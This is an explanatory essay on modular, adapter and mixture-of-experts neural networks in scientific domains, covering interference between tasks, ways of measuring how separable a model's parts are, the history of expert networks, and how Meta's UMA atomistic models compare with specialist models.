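# Modular and mixture-of-experts models in science: shared learning with separable parts

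## What are shared-backbone, adapter and expert designs, and how can they be judged?

A modular neural network has some parts that every task uses and others that serve one task or a few. In scientific work, the tasks usually correspond to domains, such as drug-like molecules, metals and catalysts, or the research literature of virology and of nuclear physics. A laboratory with several domains to cover can train a specialist model for each one, using only that domain's data, or train a single model on all the data, which is called joint training. It can also share most of a network among the domains and keep the rest in separate parts. This third approach aims to keep most of the accuracy that joint training brings, in a model whose parts can still be separated after training.

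Neither sharing all weights across domains nor giving each domain its own is always better. Meng, Tang and Wong (2026) explain in *CORTEX* that domains that share all their weights may need conflicting changes to the same weights during training, while domains with entirely separate weights cannot use the patterns they have in common. When training on one task reduces accuracy on another, the loss is usually called interference.

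Whether joint training helps also depends on model size. In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a family of models on about half a billion atomic structures from five datasets. The models predict the structures' energies and the forces within them, which otherwise require slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Among small models, joint training without experts (parallel sub-networks within a layer) always did worse than training on a single task, and adding experts brought the joint model roughly level with the single-task models. Among large models, the single-task models often overfitted, and joint training gave lower errors in most cases even without experts, though not for the forces on molecules.

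This matters for AI safety because some people favour narrow systems, which do one kind of work and lack wider abilities that could make them dangerous. If joint training improves a model in the domains it covers, that gain is an argument against narrow systems. Modular designs are relevant to the extent that they keep the gain while still letting someone remove the wider abilities.

### Four ways to divide a network

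The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) treats adapters and experts as variants of one idea, in which a network has modules, a routing function that selects which modules are active, and a rule for combining their outputs. A person can fix the routing beforehand by deciding which module handles which task, or the network can learn it during training. The designs below are ordered from most to least sharing. Routed mixtures come last because they are harder to place in that order, since nobody decides in advance what the domains share.

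With separate output heads, domains share everything except the last step. A backbone f turns an input x into a list of numbers, its features, and each domain t has a small head gₜ that turns those features into a prediction, gₜ(f(x)). Training on one domain changes the backbone and that domain's head, but not the other heads. Deleting a head is easy but may achieve little, since the features it used remain in the backbone and a new head could use them. Some joint models don't have separate heads. Wood and colleagues use one energy head for all five datasets, give the network a vector that identifies the dataset, and adjust the energies beforehand to make them comparable.

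An adapter is a small set of weights added inside the backbone and trained for one domain, usually with the backbone frozen. The best-known kind is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so that the layer multiplies its input by

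W + BA

instead of by W. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged backbone.

A low-rank adapter has far fewer weights than the matrix it modifies. At rank r, it adds r(d + k) weights to a d by k matrix, which has dk weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this count, with 4096 as an example dimension. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, the adapter adds 131,072 weights to 16.8 million, or 0.78%. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can add BA to W before running the model, then subtract it to recover W and add the adapter for another task. The operator still needs the 350-gigabyte backbone, because an adapter can't make predictions by itself.

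Domain experts give each domain more room. An expert is typically a feed-forward block, one of the standard components of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models), and the designer assigns each domain expert to one domain's data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe an earlier system, DEMix, with an expert for every domain and no shared core beside them. It does badly when some domains have little data, since every expert must then learn the basics of language from its own small portion. Their own method, GRAM, keeps a large core block that is always active and adds a small module per domain. For an input h, the layer computes

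E_core(h) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h),

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router. During training, a batch of virology text always updates the virology module and updates the core only with a set probability, which was 0.5 in their experiments on realistic data. A higher probability means more sharing and a less clean separation.

Designers can also train domain experts separately and merge them afterwards, as in the BTX and FlexOlmo systems. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) object in *EMO* that this approach needs domain labels for all the training data, that such labels are often ambiguous or hard to get, and that a fixed list of domains makes the model harder to apply to new ones.

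In a routed mixture the router learns the division of labour. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, described the sparse form of the layer. For each input the router gives every expert a score, keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs by weight:

y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts.

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight. Say that four experts get scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and k is 2. Only the two leading experts run, and if the router rescales their scores to add up to one, as in the version of Shazeer and colleagues, their weights are 0.625 and 0.375. The other two cost no computation for this input, which is how a mixture can hold very many weights and stay cheap to run. In a language model the router makes this choice afresh for every token, a word or piece of a word.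 (The experts in UMA work differently: all of them can contribute to every input, and the router looks at the composition of the whole structure and the dataset it imitates.)

The shared expert is one of two additions to the basic layer that matter for separability. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, pointed out that tokens sent to different experts often need the same common knowledge, so several experts end up storing copies of it. They had some experts process every token, whatever the router's scores, to leave the others more room for distinctive material. The layer adds the outputs of these shared experts to the weighted sum over the routed ones. Shared experts are in effect part of the backbone, so anyone who extracts a domain from such a model has to extract the shared experts too.

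The other addition is load balancing. Shazeer and colleagues saw that a router left to itself tends to settle on the same few experts, because the experts it favours early train faster and so attract still more inputs. Dai and colleagues counter this with a penalty proportional to

Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, scaled so that an even spread gives 1, and Pᵢ is the average score that the router gives it. With 64 routed experts and 8 active per token, the sum is 1 when the load is perfectly even and 8 when the same eight experts take everything.

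Balancing keeps all the experts in use, but it can hinder separation by domain. Wang and colleagues note that a penalty computed over only a few documents at a time pushes the model to spread each document's tokens across many experts. In the standard mixture they trained, experts specialised in prepositions, proper names and the like more than in subject areas, so no part of the model can be identified as the chemistry part.

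### How much of the gain survives

To compare these designs one needs a number for what they keep of joint training's advantage. For a given domain and error measure, this is the benefit retained:

benefit retained = (specialist error − modular error) / (specialist error − joint error).

If the specialist has an error of 20, the modular model 16 and the joint model 15, joint training reduces the error by 5 and the modular design reduces it by 4, so the benefit retained is 4/5, or 0.8. The value is 0 if the modular model matches the specialist, negative if it is worse than the specialist, and above 1 if it beats the joint model.

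The ratio only makes sense when joint training helped. If the specialist's error is 15 and the joint model's is 20, a modular model with an error of 16 scores (15 − 16) / (15 − 20) = 0.2, which looks like a modest success even though the model is worse than the specialist. A modular model with an error of 14, better than both, would score −0.2. When the specialist and the joint model are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, and small random differences between training runs can produce almost any value. Joint training harmed the small UMA models, so for them it is more useful to compare the errors directly.

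Even where the ratio applies, the models it compares should have had similar data and computing power, and it isn't always obvious what counts as similar. The original small UMA model has 150 million weights but uses only about 6 million for any one structure. A specialist model with 6 million weights takes about as much computation to run but has far fewer weights in total.

Another problem with benefit retained is that the last point of improvement usually takes far more training than the first, so a score of 0.8 can hide a large shortfall in effective training. Roland and colleagues instead use a compute ratio. They find the moment in an ordinary joint training run when the joint model's loss (its prediction error on held-out data) matched the modular model's, then divide the training used up to that moment by the training in the whole run. On a dataset of synthetic children's stories,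 GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separate models, each trained without the topics to be withheld. The compute ratio requires the joint model's whole learning curve, which many scientific papers do not publish, so benefit retained is more widely usable.

### What counts as separable

Taking a model apart can mean extraction or removal. Extraction keeps only the parts that one domain needs and uses them as a narrow model, as for a laboratory that wants just a catalyst tool. Removal deletes the parts assigned to one domain and keeps the rest, as for a general science assistant that should exclude virology.

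Subtracting BA removes a LoRA adapter exactly and restores the original backbone. But extracting a working module means keeping the entire backbone with the adapter, including whatever the backbone could do in other domains. Removal is exact only for the weights, so if the backbone had already learned some virology from its own training data, subtracting a virology adapter leaves that knowledge in place.

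Four questions make up the tests of separability:

1. Does the part work alone, together with whatever shared parts it needs?
2. Does removing it lower the target capability?
3. Does the rest of the model survive the removal?
4. Does the capability stay low in a relearning test, that is, after a fixed and small amount of further training on the removed domain?

Passing one of these tests does not imply passing another. EMO, the model of Wang and colleagues, is a routed mixture. During training, its router must choose the experts for all the tokens in a document from a common pool. When the team kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 1 percentage point, against 10 or more in a standard mixture, so the part works alone. Deleting those experts might not remove the subject from the model, however, since the other three quarters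 may hold much of the same knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off experts to withhold risky capabilities, but only as a future use. A safety argument would also need to measure what the extracted model can still do outside its subject, because a good score in mathematics does not show how much biology it retains.

Meng and colleagues propose a selective lesion score, which measures how disabling a module affects the domain it is paired with. The fair comparison is a model that never trained on the removed module's data, which will usually still have some capability in that domain. In the children's stories experiment, a model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still reached a compute ratio of 0.65 on them, because general language skill carries over. GRAM with the deadlines module disabled scored 0.61.

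In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed much of a model's hazardous knowledge while largely preserving its general knowledge. Their method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge from an already trained mixture-of-experts model into newly added experts, then deletes those experts. In one version of the language model Qwen3.5, accuracy on a hazardous biology benchmark fell by 48.4 points, while the score on a general knowledge test changed by less than 3. Some hazardous knowledge remained in the other weights, so the team added a light unlearning step to remove it.

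The relearning test is the hardest to pass. Roland and colleagues train each model on 512 sequences from the removed domain, about half a million tokens, and record the best result it reaches. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that adjusts a finished model without deleting any part of it, seemed to work before this test, but the retraining undid most of its effect. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as models trained on filtered data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar contrast between unlearning after training and a method that confines knowledge to designated weights during training. The half-million-token budget represents an adversary with limited resources. Roland and colleagues expect that with much more data, even a model that never saw the domain would partly learn it.

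Results from different kinds of retraining are hard to compare. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen3.5 models on 250 million tokens of standard post-training data. On the hazardous biology benchmark, the best unlearning baseline rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%, while REX rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. But REX restores the removed experts for this training and removes them again before release. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of what happens when a developer continues training its own model than of what an outsider could recover from the released weights.

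## Why did researchers first split networks into modules?

Researchers began to split neural networks into modules in the late 1980s, mainly to keep tasks from interfering with each other. A single network that learned two tasks at once often learned them slowly. In the early papers on expert networks, researchers judged a split by how fast and how accurately the system learned. They did not test whether the rest of the system would still work if an expert were removed.

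### From vision to vowels

The first example came from brain science. In primates, one visual pathway identifies objects and another registers where they are. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, used small neural networks to explore why a brain might separate the two jobs. Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, rebuilt their model and describes it in detail. The input was a 5 by 5 grid of cells, each on or off. Each image showed one of nine shapes at one of nine positions, giving 81 possible images. The network had nine output units for the shapes and nine for the positions. Between the input and output were 18 hidden units. In one version, every hidden unit fed all the outputs. In the other, some hidden units fed only the shape outputs and the rest fed only the position outputs.

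Rueckl and colleagues found that the split helped only when both streams had enough units. O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990), in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, recall that the hidden units had to be divided in the right proportion. The proportion presumably mattered because the position task, which a network with no hidden units can learn, is much easier.

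Bullinaria attributed the advantage of modules to reduced interference, because a hidden unit that serves several outputs tends to receive conflicting corrections to its incoming weights. But he also found that the advantage depended on the error measure used in training. He simulated populations of 200 networks that could inherit and mutate their architecture. When the networks trained on squared error, as in the founding 1989 example, the populations evolved towards separate modules. With cross-entropy, another standard error measure, they evolved towards fully shared networks, which learned better than the modular ones. When he doubled the hidden units to 36 and kept squared error, the outcome varied between runs.

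Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) used the same two tasks but let the system learn how to divide them among several expert networks, with a gating network acting as the router. Bullinaria credits such systems with faster learning, better generalisation, less interference between tasks and less forgetting of earlier ones.

In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan gave a later version of the system an image and a signal indicating which task to perform. Its three experts had 36, 18 and zero hidden units. In every simulation, the expert without hidden units learned the position task and one of the larger experts learned to recognise shapes, so the system matched the size of the expert to the difficulty of the task. They also trained six experts to control a simulated robot arm that carried different loads. The gate received only the identity of each load, not its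 mass, yet the experts came to specialise in light, medium or heavy loads, and the system learned significantly faster than a single network.

The best-known paper of this group is *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues begin it with their motive, which is that interference makes a single network trained on different subtasks learn slowly and generalise poorly. With separate experts, an error on one input changes only the gate and the experts responsible for that input.

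This separation depends on the training objective. In earlier designs, the system blended the experts' outputs and compared the blend with the target, so the correction to each expert depended on all the others. Suppose the target is 1, two experts output 0.4 and 0.8, and the gate weights them equally. The blend is 0.6, so training raises both outputs. If the second expert's output later moves to 1.8, the blend becomes 1.1 and training lowers the first expert's output, even though 0.4 is still too low. Jacobs and colleagues compared each expert with the target separately. For a single output, the error is

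E = Σ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)²,

where d is the target, oᵢ is the output of expert i and pᵢ is the probability that the gate selects it. The correction to the first expert now always points from 0.4 towards 1. Meanwhile the gate shifts weight to experts that do better than the weighted average, so each training case tends to end up with one expert. (Their simulations used a logarithmic variant of this error, which trains the best-fitting expert faster at the start.)

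The routed mixtures in today's language models again add up the outputs of the active experts. Experts that run together can therefore learn to compensate for one another, which makes it harder to remove one.

Jacobs and colleagues used their method to classify four vowels from two frequency measurements of each recording. They trained on 50 speakers and tested on another 25. Each expert could separate vowels only with a single straight line. Mixtures of four and eight experts needed 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the data on average, while ordinary networks with about as many weights needed 2,209 and 2,435. All of them classified 90% of the test cases correctly, so splitting the network shortened training but didn't improve accuracy.

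Other results on vowels differ on what the benefit was. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1990) reported that mixtures of experts consistently generalised better than a single network on many variations of a vowel task. An informal re-implementation, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, also had better average accuracy than a single network of equal size, but did not reproduce the twofold gain in speed.

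### When two gradients conflict

Interference between tasks can be described using their gradients. The gradient of a task's loss lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. A network with two tasks usually steps against the sum of their gradients, g₁ + g₂. The two gradients conflict when their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is negative. A small step against only one task's gradient then raises the other task's loss.

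Take a network with two weights, where g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). The inner product is −2, so the gradients conflict. Their sum is (−1, 1), and a step of size η against it changes the weights by (η, −η). To a first approximation, the change in each loss is the inner product of its gradient with that step:

- task 1: 1 × η + 0 × (−η) = η
- task 2: −2 × η + 1 × (−η) = −3η

The step lowers task 2's loss by 3η but raises task 1's by η. The total loss still falls by 2η, which is what the step is meant to achieve.

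Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argue that conflict between tasks' gradients is not harmful on its own but becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the losses curve sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step. Because the slopes change quickly along the way, the dominant task improves less than expected from the gradients, and the other task worsens more.

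Their method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. If g₁ and g₂ conflict, it replaces g₁ by

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂,

and treats g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁. In the example, |g₂|² is 5 and |g₁|² is 1. The new gradients are (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4) and (−2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1), which add up to (0.2, 1.4). A step of size η against this sum lowers task 1's loss by 0.2η and task 2's by η. Both tasks now improve, though the total falls by only 1.2η. The plain step has exactly the same length and lowers the total by 2η, so over one small step PCGrad trades some overall progress for a better deal for task 1.

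In simulated robot control, sharing one network across tasks was clearly worthwhile once PCGrad improved the training. Yu and colleagues reported that, with PCGrad, one network learned all the tasks in a set of 10 and about 70% of those in a set of 50. Without it, a shared network learned less than half of either set, with or without separate output heads. Networks trained separately for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the small set and 15 million more on the large one.

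### Do the special optimisers help?

PCGrad is one of several special optimisers, training methods that handle each task's gradient separately to reduce interference. In the example above, its combined gradient, (0.2, 1.4), equals 3g₁ + 1.4g₂, so multiplying task 1's loss by 3 and task 2's by 1.4 would have produced the same step. PCGrad recalculates these weights at every step. If the best weights hardly change during training, researchers could choose them in advance and use less computation.

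Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested this on translation. They trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. The results formed a trade-off curve, along which one language can improve only if the other gets worse. PCGrad and the other special optimisers all gave results on this same curve. In most runs, the weights these optimisers implicitly gave each task barely changed, so they behaved much like a fixed weighting.

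The special optimisers did worse when one language had little data. French had about 41 million training examples and Romanian about 0.6 million. A single weighting of roughly 30 to 70 gave the best held-out results for both languages, while the special optimisers stayed close to equal weights and generalised significantly worse.

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) added up the task losses with equal weights and used standard techniques from single-task training, such as dropout and early stopping, to limit overfitting or stabilise training. No specialised multi-task optimiser consistently beat this plain sum, either in image recognition or in reinforcement learning, where Yu and colleagues had reported their largest gains. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised optimisers work partly by reducing overfitting,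 which methods that need less computation can also do.

Part of the earlier advantage may also have come from poorly tuned baselines. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues simulated such searches with different starting values and found that the choice of starting value affected the results 6 to 7 times as much as the random seed did. A new optimiser can therefore seem better, even across repeated runs, when the baseline only needed a better learning rate.

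The strongest argument for special optimisers is that tuning weights takes too much computation when there are many tasks. Trying nine ratios is enough for two languages, but a similar search over 40 tasks would be impractical. Kurin and colleagues' results weaken this argument because their baseline needs no task weights. Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Xin and colleagues show that no method can beat a well-chosen weighting when the losses are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but neural network losses aren't convex. I don't think the evidence rules out every special optimiser, but a new one should have to beat a tuned weighted sum.

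### Three causes of interference

Opposed gradients are only one cause of interference. It can also occur because the network has too little capacity or its training data contains inconsistent labels, and each cause needs a different remedy.

When gradients oppose each other but some setting of the weights would serve both tasks well, the problem is how training reaches that setting. The easiest remedy is to reweight the losses. Another is to change the architecture so that the tasks have separate weights where their gradients conflict. If task 2 never uses expert A, it adds nothing to the gradient of A's weights, so it can't interfere there. Partial separation also reduces interference. A router that gives A a weight of 0.9 for task 1 and 0.1 for task 2 scales the two gradients on A by those amounts. Other things being equal, their inner product shrinks to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of what it would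 be if both tasks used A fully.

Multi-gate mixtures apply this idea by giving each task its own router over a common pool of experts, so tasks can share experts when they agree and use different ones when they conflict. X-MOD, a multilingual language model, fixes the division in advance by giving each language its own module inside otherwise shared layers. In both designs, tasks can still conflict in the weights they share. Yu and colleagues applied PCGrad only to the shared weights of a routing network, which sends different tasks through different modules. On a set of 20 image classification tasks, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.5%.

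A network can also be too small for any setting of its weights to serve both tasks well. Changing the direction of each training step can then only produce another compromise, and the remedy is a larger network. When Xin and colleagues made their translation model up to four times as deep, the whole trade-off curve improved, so both languages could gain at once. The deepest model trained at about 5.5 steps per second, slightly faster than the smallest model did with one of the special optimisers. Wood and colleagues found a similar pattern in their atomistic models, where joint training hurt the small models and mostly helped the large ones.

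Dividing a network into experts usually adds weights as well as separating tasks. If a mixture of experts outperforms a smaller shared network, the reason could be either the extra capacity or the separation.

When labels are inconsistent, the same input has different targets in different datasets. For example, two datasets might give the same molecule's energy as 1 and 3 because they used different methods of calculation. A network that can't distinguish the datasets will minimise its squared error by predicting 2, which is wrong by 1 for both, and more capacity won't help. The remedy is to make the labels comparable or to give the network a signal that identifies which dataset to imitate, and Wood and colleagues do both. The signal in Jacobs and Jordan's vision experiment had the same function, since the correct answer for an image could be either the object's shape or its position.

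Inconsistent labels also produce opposed gradients. If two datasets label the same input 1 and 3, the slopes of the two squared errors at a prediction of 2 are 2 and −2, so PCGrad would cancel both and stop. If training could change only the prediction, PCGrad would stop anywhere between 1 and 3, because the slopes have opposite signs throughout that range. Yu and colleagues prove that their method can get stuck in this way, though they expect the randomness of ordinary training to make it unlikely. A negative inner product therefore shows that two tasks require conflicting updates, but not why. Finding the cause requires trying the remedies in turn: telling the network which dataset each example comes from, enlarging the network, then changing the weighting.

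The experiments on special optimisers used images, translation and simulated robots, so they offer only indirect evidence about scientific models. Inconsistent labels probably matter more in science, where datasets often come from different instruments or different approximations to the same physics.

### What a module has to contain

A module can reduce interference without containing a whole capability. It only has to hold the weights that need different values for different tasks, and the rest can stay in the backbone.

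In the vowel experiment of Jacobs and colleagues, an expert did not always learn a complete skill. In one mixture of four experts, two shared the slightly curved boundary between the vowels of "had" and "hod", with one expert's straight line forming the left part and the other's forming the right. Deleting either expert would have made the mixture worse at telling the vowels apart without cleanly removing that ability. Another expert contributed nothing. Across all their simulations, only two or three experts stayed active, whether the mixture started with four or eight.

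Selective damage also does not prove that the damaged part was self-contained. Neuropsychologists often infer separate modules when one patient loses one ability but keeps another, and a second patient shows the reverse. However, Bullinaria cites work in which damage to different parts of a single network produced this pattern without separate modules.

The same problem would arise with a virology module trained only to reduce interference. The module might hold the terms and conventions specific to virology, while the backbone held most of the biology that virologists rely on. A designer who wants to remove virology has to control where the model stores that knowledge during training, as GRAM does.

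## Do routed experts match specialists in atomistic simulation?

Scientists use atomistic simulation to predict how molecules and materials behave from the positions of their atoms. Each step requires the energy of the whole structure and the force on every atom. The forces can be calculated from the energy, since the force on an atom is how steeply the energy falls as the atom moves. A program uses the forces to move the atoms a tiny distance, recalculates the forces and repeats, often thousands or millions of times.

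The standard way to calculate the energy is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a structure twice as large takes about eight times as long. A machine-learning interatomic potential is a model trained on examples to reproduce DFT results. Its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms, and Wood and colleagues say that it can cut a calculation from hours to less than a second. Many of these models cover a single domain. UMA covers five, so its results show how a joint model with experts compares with specialists.

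### Why the datasets disagree

DFT results depend on settings the user chooses. An important one is the functional, a formula that approximates how electrons affect one another. Researchers who study inorganic materials often use the PBE functional, while those who study molecules may prefer ωB97M-V. Two calculations on the same atoms in the same positions can therefore give different energies, which is how inconsistent labels arise in this field.

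Each of UMA's five training datasets has its own settings:

| Dataset | Domain | Structures (millions) | Elements | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMat24 | Inorganic materials | 101 | 89 | PBE |
| OMol25 | Molecules | 76 | 83 | ωB97M-V |
| OC20++ | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 229 | 56 | RPBE |
| OMC25 | Molecular crystals | 25 | 12 | PBE with a dispersion correction |
| ODAC25 | Metal-organic frameworks, for capturing carbon dioxide | 29 | 70 | PBE with a dispersion correction |

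Wood and colleagues first remove most of the difference between the energy scales. For each atom in a structure, they subtract the energy that the dataset's settings give for that atom in isolation, then add the element's heat of formation, which is the same for every dataset. For example, if two sets of settings give a structure's energy as −100 and −130, and the total for its isolated atoms as −98 and −128, the subtraction leaves −2 in both cases.

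Smaller disagreements remain about how strongly the atoms bind, so the network also needs the vector that identifies the dataset. The March 2026 version, UMA-S-1.2, replaces the single energy head of earlier versions with task-specific heads.

The potential described in *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026) handles the problem similarly. Each training structure carries a label for its DFT settings, called the calculation mode, and users choose a mode when they make predictions. Data calculated in one mode can also improve predictions in another, a benefit that separate specialists would lose.

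### How UMA merges its experts

Most of the weights in UMA's small and medium models are in a mixture of linear experts. Each expert is a matrix Wₖ, and the router gives it a weight αₖ between 0 and 1. For an input x, the layer's output is

y = Σ αₖ(Wₖx),

where the weights αₖ add up to 1. The router calculates them from the elements in the structure, its total charge, its spin (which depends on its unpaired electrons) and the dataset to imitate.

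Wood and colleagues deliberately left the atoms' positions out of this calculation. If the router switched between experts as the atoms moved, the predicted energy could jump, and the simulation could gain or lose energy for no physical reason. Leaving out the positions also means that the weights stay constant throughout a simulation. Because the experts are linear, a user can merge them before it starts:

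W* = Σ αₖWₖ, so that y = W*x.

If two experts are single numbers, 2 and 6, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, they merge into 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. For an input of 10, running the experts separately gives 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30, and the merged expert also gives 3 × 10 = 30.

The original small UMA model uses so few of its weights for any one structure because it merges its experts. On one Nvidia H100 chip, the merged model runs 16 steps per second for a system of 1,000 atoms and can fit 100,000 atoms in memory. Running the experts without merging them is about as fast but takes more memory.

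A merged model is probably too narrow to serve as a specialist for a whole domain, because its weights suit one combination of elements, charge, spin and dataset. A chemist screening a thousand alloys of different composition has to merge the experts a thousand times, and each merge requires all of them.

Removing a task is harder because tasks share experts. Suppose a second task gives the same two experts weights of 0.25 and 0.75, so their merged value is 5. To disable this task, an operator deletes the expert with the value 6. The first task's merged value then drops from 3 to 1.5. If the operator rescales the remaining weight to 1, the merged value is 2 for both tasks, which is wrong for both. UMA's router gives every expert at least a little weight in every task, so deleting any expert changes every task. The damage to other tasks would be small only if they hardly used the deleted expert.

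Wood and colleagues averaged the router's weights over 50,000 validation structures to see which experts each dataset uses. Catalysts and inorganic materials share many experts, so removing one domain's experts would probably reduce accuracy on the other. Molecules share a few experts with molecular crystals and hardly any with the other three datasets, which makes the molecular experts the best candidates for removal. However, an expert's average weight does not measure how much accuracy depends on it.

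### Larger models need experts less

Experts helped most in the small models, where they made joint training comparable to single-task training. Going from 1 to 8 experts lowered the loss significantly. Going to 32 brought a smaller gain, and going to 128 brought a negligible one.

One experiment suggests that extra capacity explains at least part of this benefit. Wood and colleagues put eight linear experts into each of two 6-million-weight networks with very different designs, then trained both on OMol25 alone, so there was no second dataset to conflict with it. Results still improved by 10% on average in both networks. The gain was 25% and 21% for biomolecules but only 0% and 3% for neutral organic molecules. OMol25 contains varied chemistry, so the experts may still have reduced interference between kinds of molecule. But inconsistent DFT settings can't explain the gain, because OMol25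 uses the same functional throughout.

The advantage of experts also shrinks as models grow. At the size of UMA-M, the medium model, a model with eight experts matched a dense model (one without experts) with about 2.5 times as many active weights, so an expert model that uses 50 million weights for each structure would match a dense model of about 125 million. This saves computation but not storage, because the eight experts together hold many more weights than the dense model. In a larger model, with 700 million active weights and 5.6 billion in total, experts gave only a marginal improvement over the dense design. Wood and colleagues suspect that the amount of data had become the limiting factor.

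Their large model, UMA-L, has 700 million weights and no experts, yet it mostly beat single-task models of the same size and design. Wood and colleagues made this comparison early in training, before the final fine-tuning. On the forces on molecules, where UMA-L did not win, both kinds of model already had errors below 10 meV/Å. (A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, and an Å, or ångström, is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

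This comparison may overstate the benefit of joint training for a laboratory that needs only one domain. A network of 700 million weights can overfit a single dataset, as it did on the forces in OMat24, but the laboratory could train a smaller specialist instead. On WBM, a test set of crystals that differ from the training data, UMA-L has an energy error of 17.6 meV per atom, while specialists with 30 million and 86 million weights have errors of 16.2 and 14.9. UMA-L does slightly better than both on forces.

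The effect of model size is inconvenient for anyone who wants separable parts. Joint training without experts helped only in the large model, and UMA-L has no experts to extract or remove. Developers could add experts at that size, but the accuracy gain gives them little reason to.

### Where specialists still do better

Wood and colleagues claim that a single UMA model performs similarly to or better than specialised models without any fine-tuning. Their own tables support this only in part. Here are the errors of UMA-M-1.1, an updated medium model, and of specialists on held-out tests:

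| Domain | Specialist | Energy error (UMA / specialist) | Force error (UMA / specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inorganic materials (WBM) | eqV2-OMat | 18.2 / 14.9 | 50.7 / 46.3 |
| Inorganic materials (WBM) | eSEN-30M-OMat | 18.2 / 16.2 | 50.7 / 49.6 |
| Catalysts, unfamiliar cases | eqV2-OC20 | 45.5 / 306.5 | 20.2 / 15.7 |
| Molecules (PDB-TM) | eSEN-sm-cons | 0.50 / 0.83 | 10.1 / 12.7 |
| Molecular crystals | eSEN-S-OMC | 0.84 / 1.05 | 2.8 / 5.4 |
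| Metal-organic frameworks, unfamiliar cases | eqV2-ODAC | 294.1 / 316.0 | 10.3 / 7.2 |

UMA has the lower energy error in four of the five domains but the lower force error in only two. Force errors are in meV/Å, and energy errors are in meV per atom, except for catalysts and metal-organic frameworks. For those two, the energy errors are in meV and refer to the adsorption energy, which is the change in energy when a molecule attaches to the surface or framework.

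On materials, eqV2-OMat has the lowest errors, but it predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy, which can make long simulations unreliable. The eSEN specialist derives its forces from the energy and has lower errors than UMA-M, with 30 million weights against the 50 million that UMA-M activates for each structure. UMA-M-1.1 achieved the best score on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials, at 0.929 against 0.925 for the best specialist. But Wood and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on two more materials datasets, so this result can't support the claim about models without fine-tuning.

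The largest gain in the table, on catalysts, may have little to do with joint training. The older specialists predict the adsorption energy directly from the combined structure. UMA predicts the total energy of the surface with the molecule attached, then subtracts the energies of the clean surface and of the molecule alone. Wood and colleagues note that total-energy models may account better for how a surface rearranges, so the large gain is "not completely unexpected". Their comparison doesn't include a specialist trained to predict total energies, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the method. On forces, where the subtraction makes no difference, the specialist is ahead.

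UMA-M's advantage on molecules and molecular crystals comes partly from its size, because the specialists for both are small models. The small UMA-S-1.1 roughly matches them on energy, with errors of 0.84 against 0.83 for molecules and 1.03 against 1.05 for molecular crystals. Its error on molecular forces is higher, at 15.5 against 12.7.

A better-controlled comparison is between the original small UMA model and a small specialist trained on the same molecular data. Across ten molecular test sets, the specialist had the lower energy error in six and the lower force error in seven, mostly by small margins. It is fair to call the two models comparable, though the specialist is slightly more accurate overall.

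Molecular crystals benefited more from joint training. On crystal structures from an international blind test, the original small UMA model had an average error of 2.69 kJ/mol in the energy that holds the crystal together, compared with 6.18 kJ/mol for the specialist trained only on OMC25. Wood and colleagues attribute the gain to complementary information in the other datasets, such as OMol25. Molecular crystals share some experts with molecules, so removing the molecular experts might reduce this gain.

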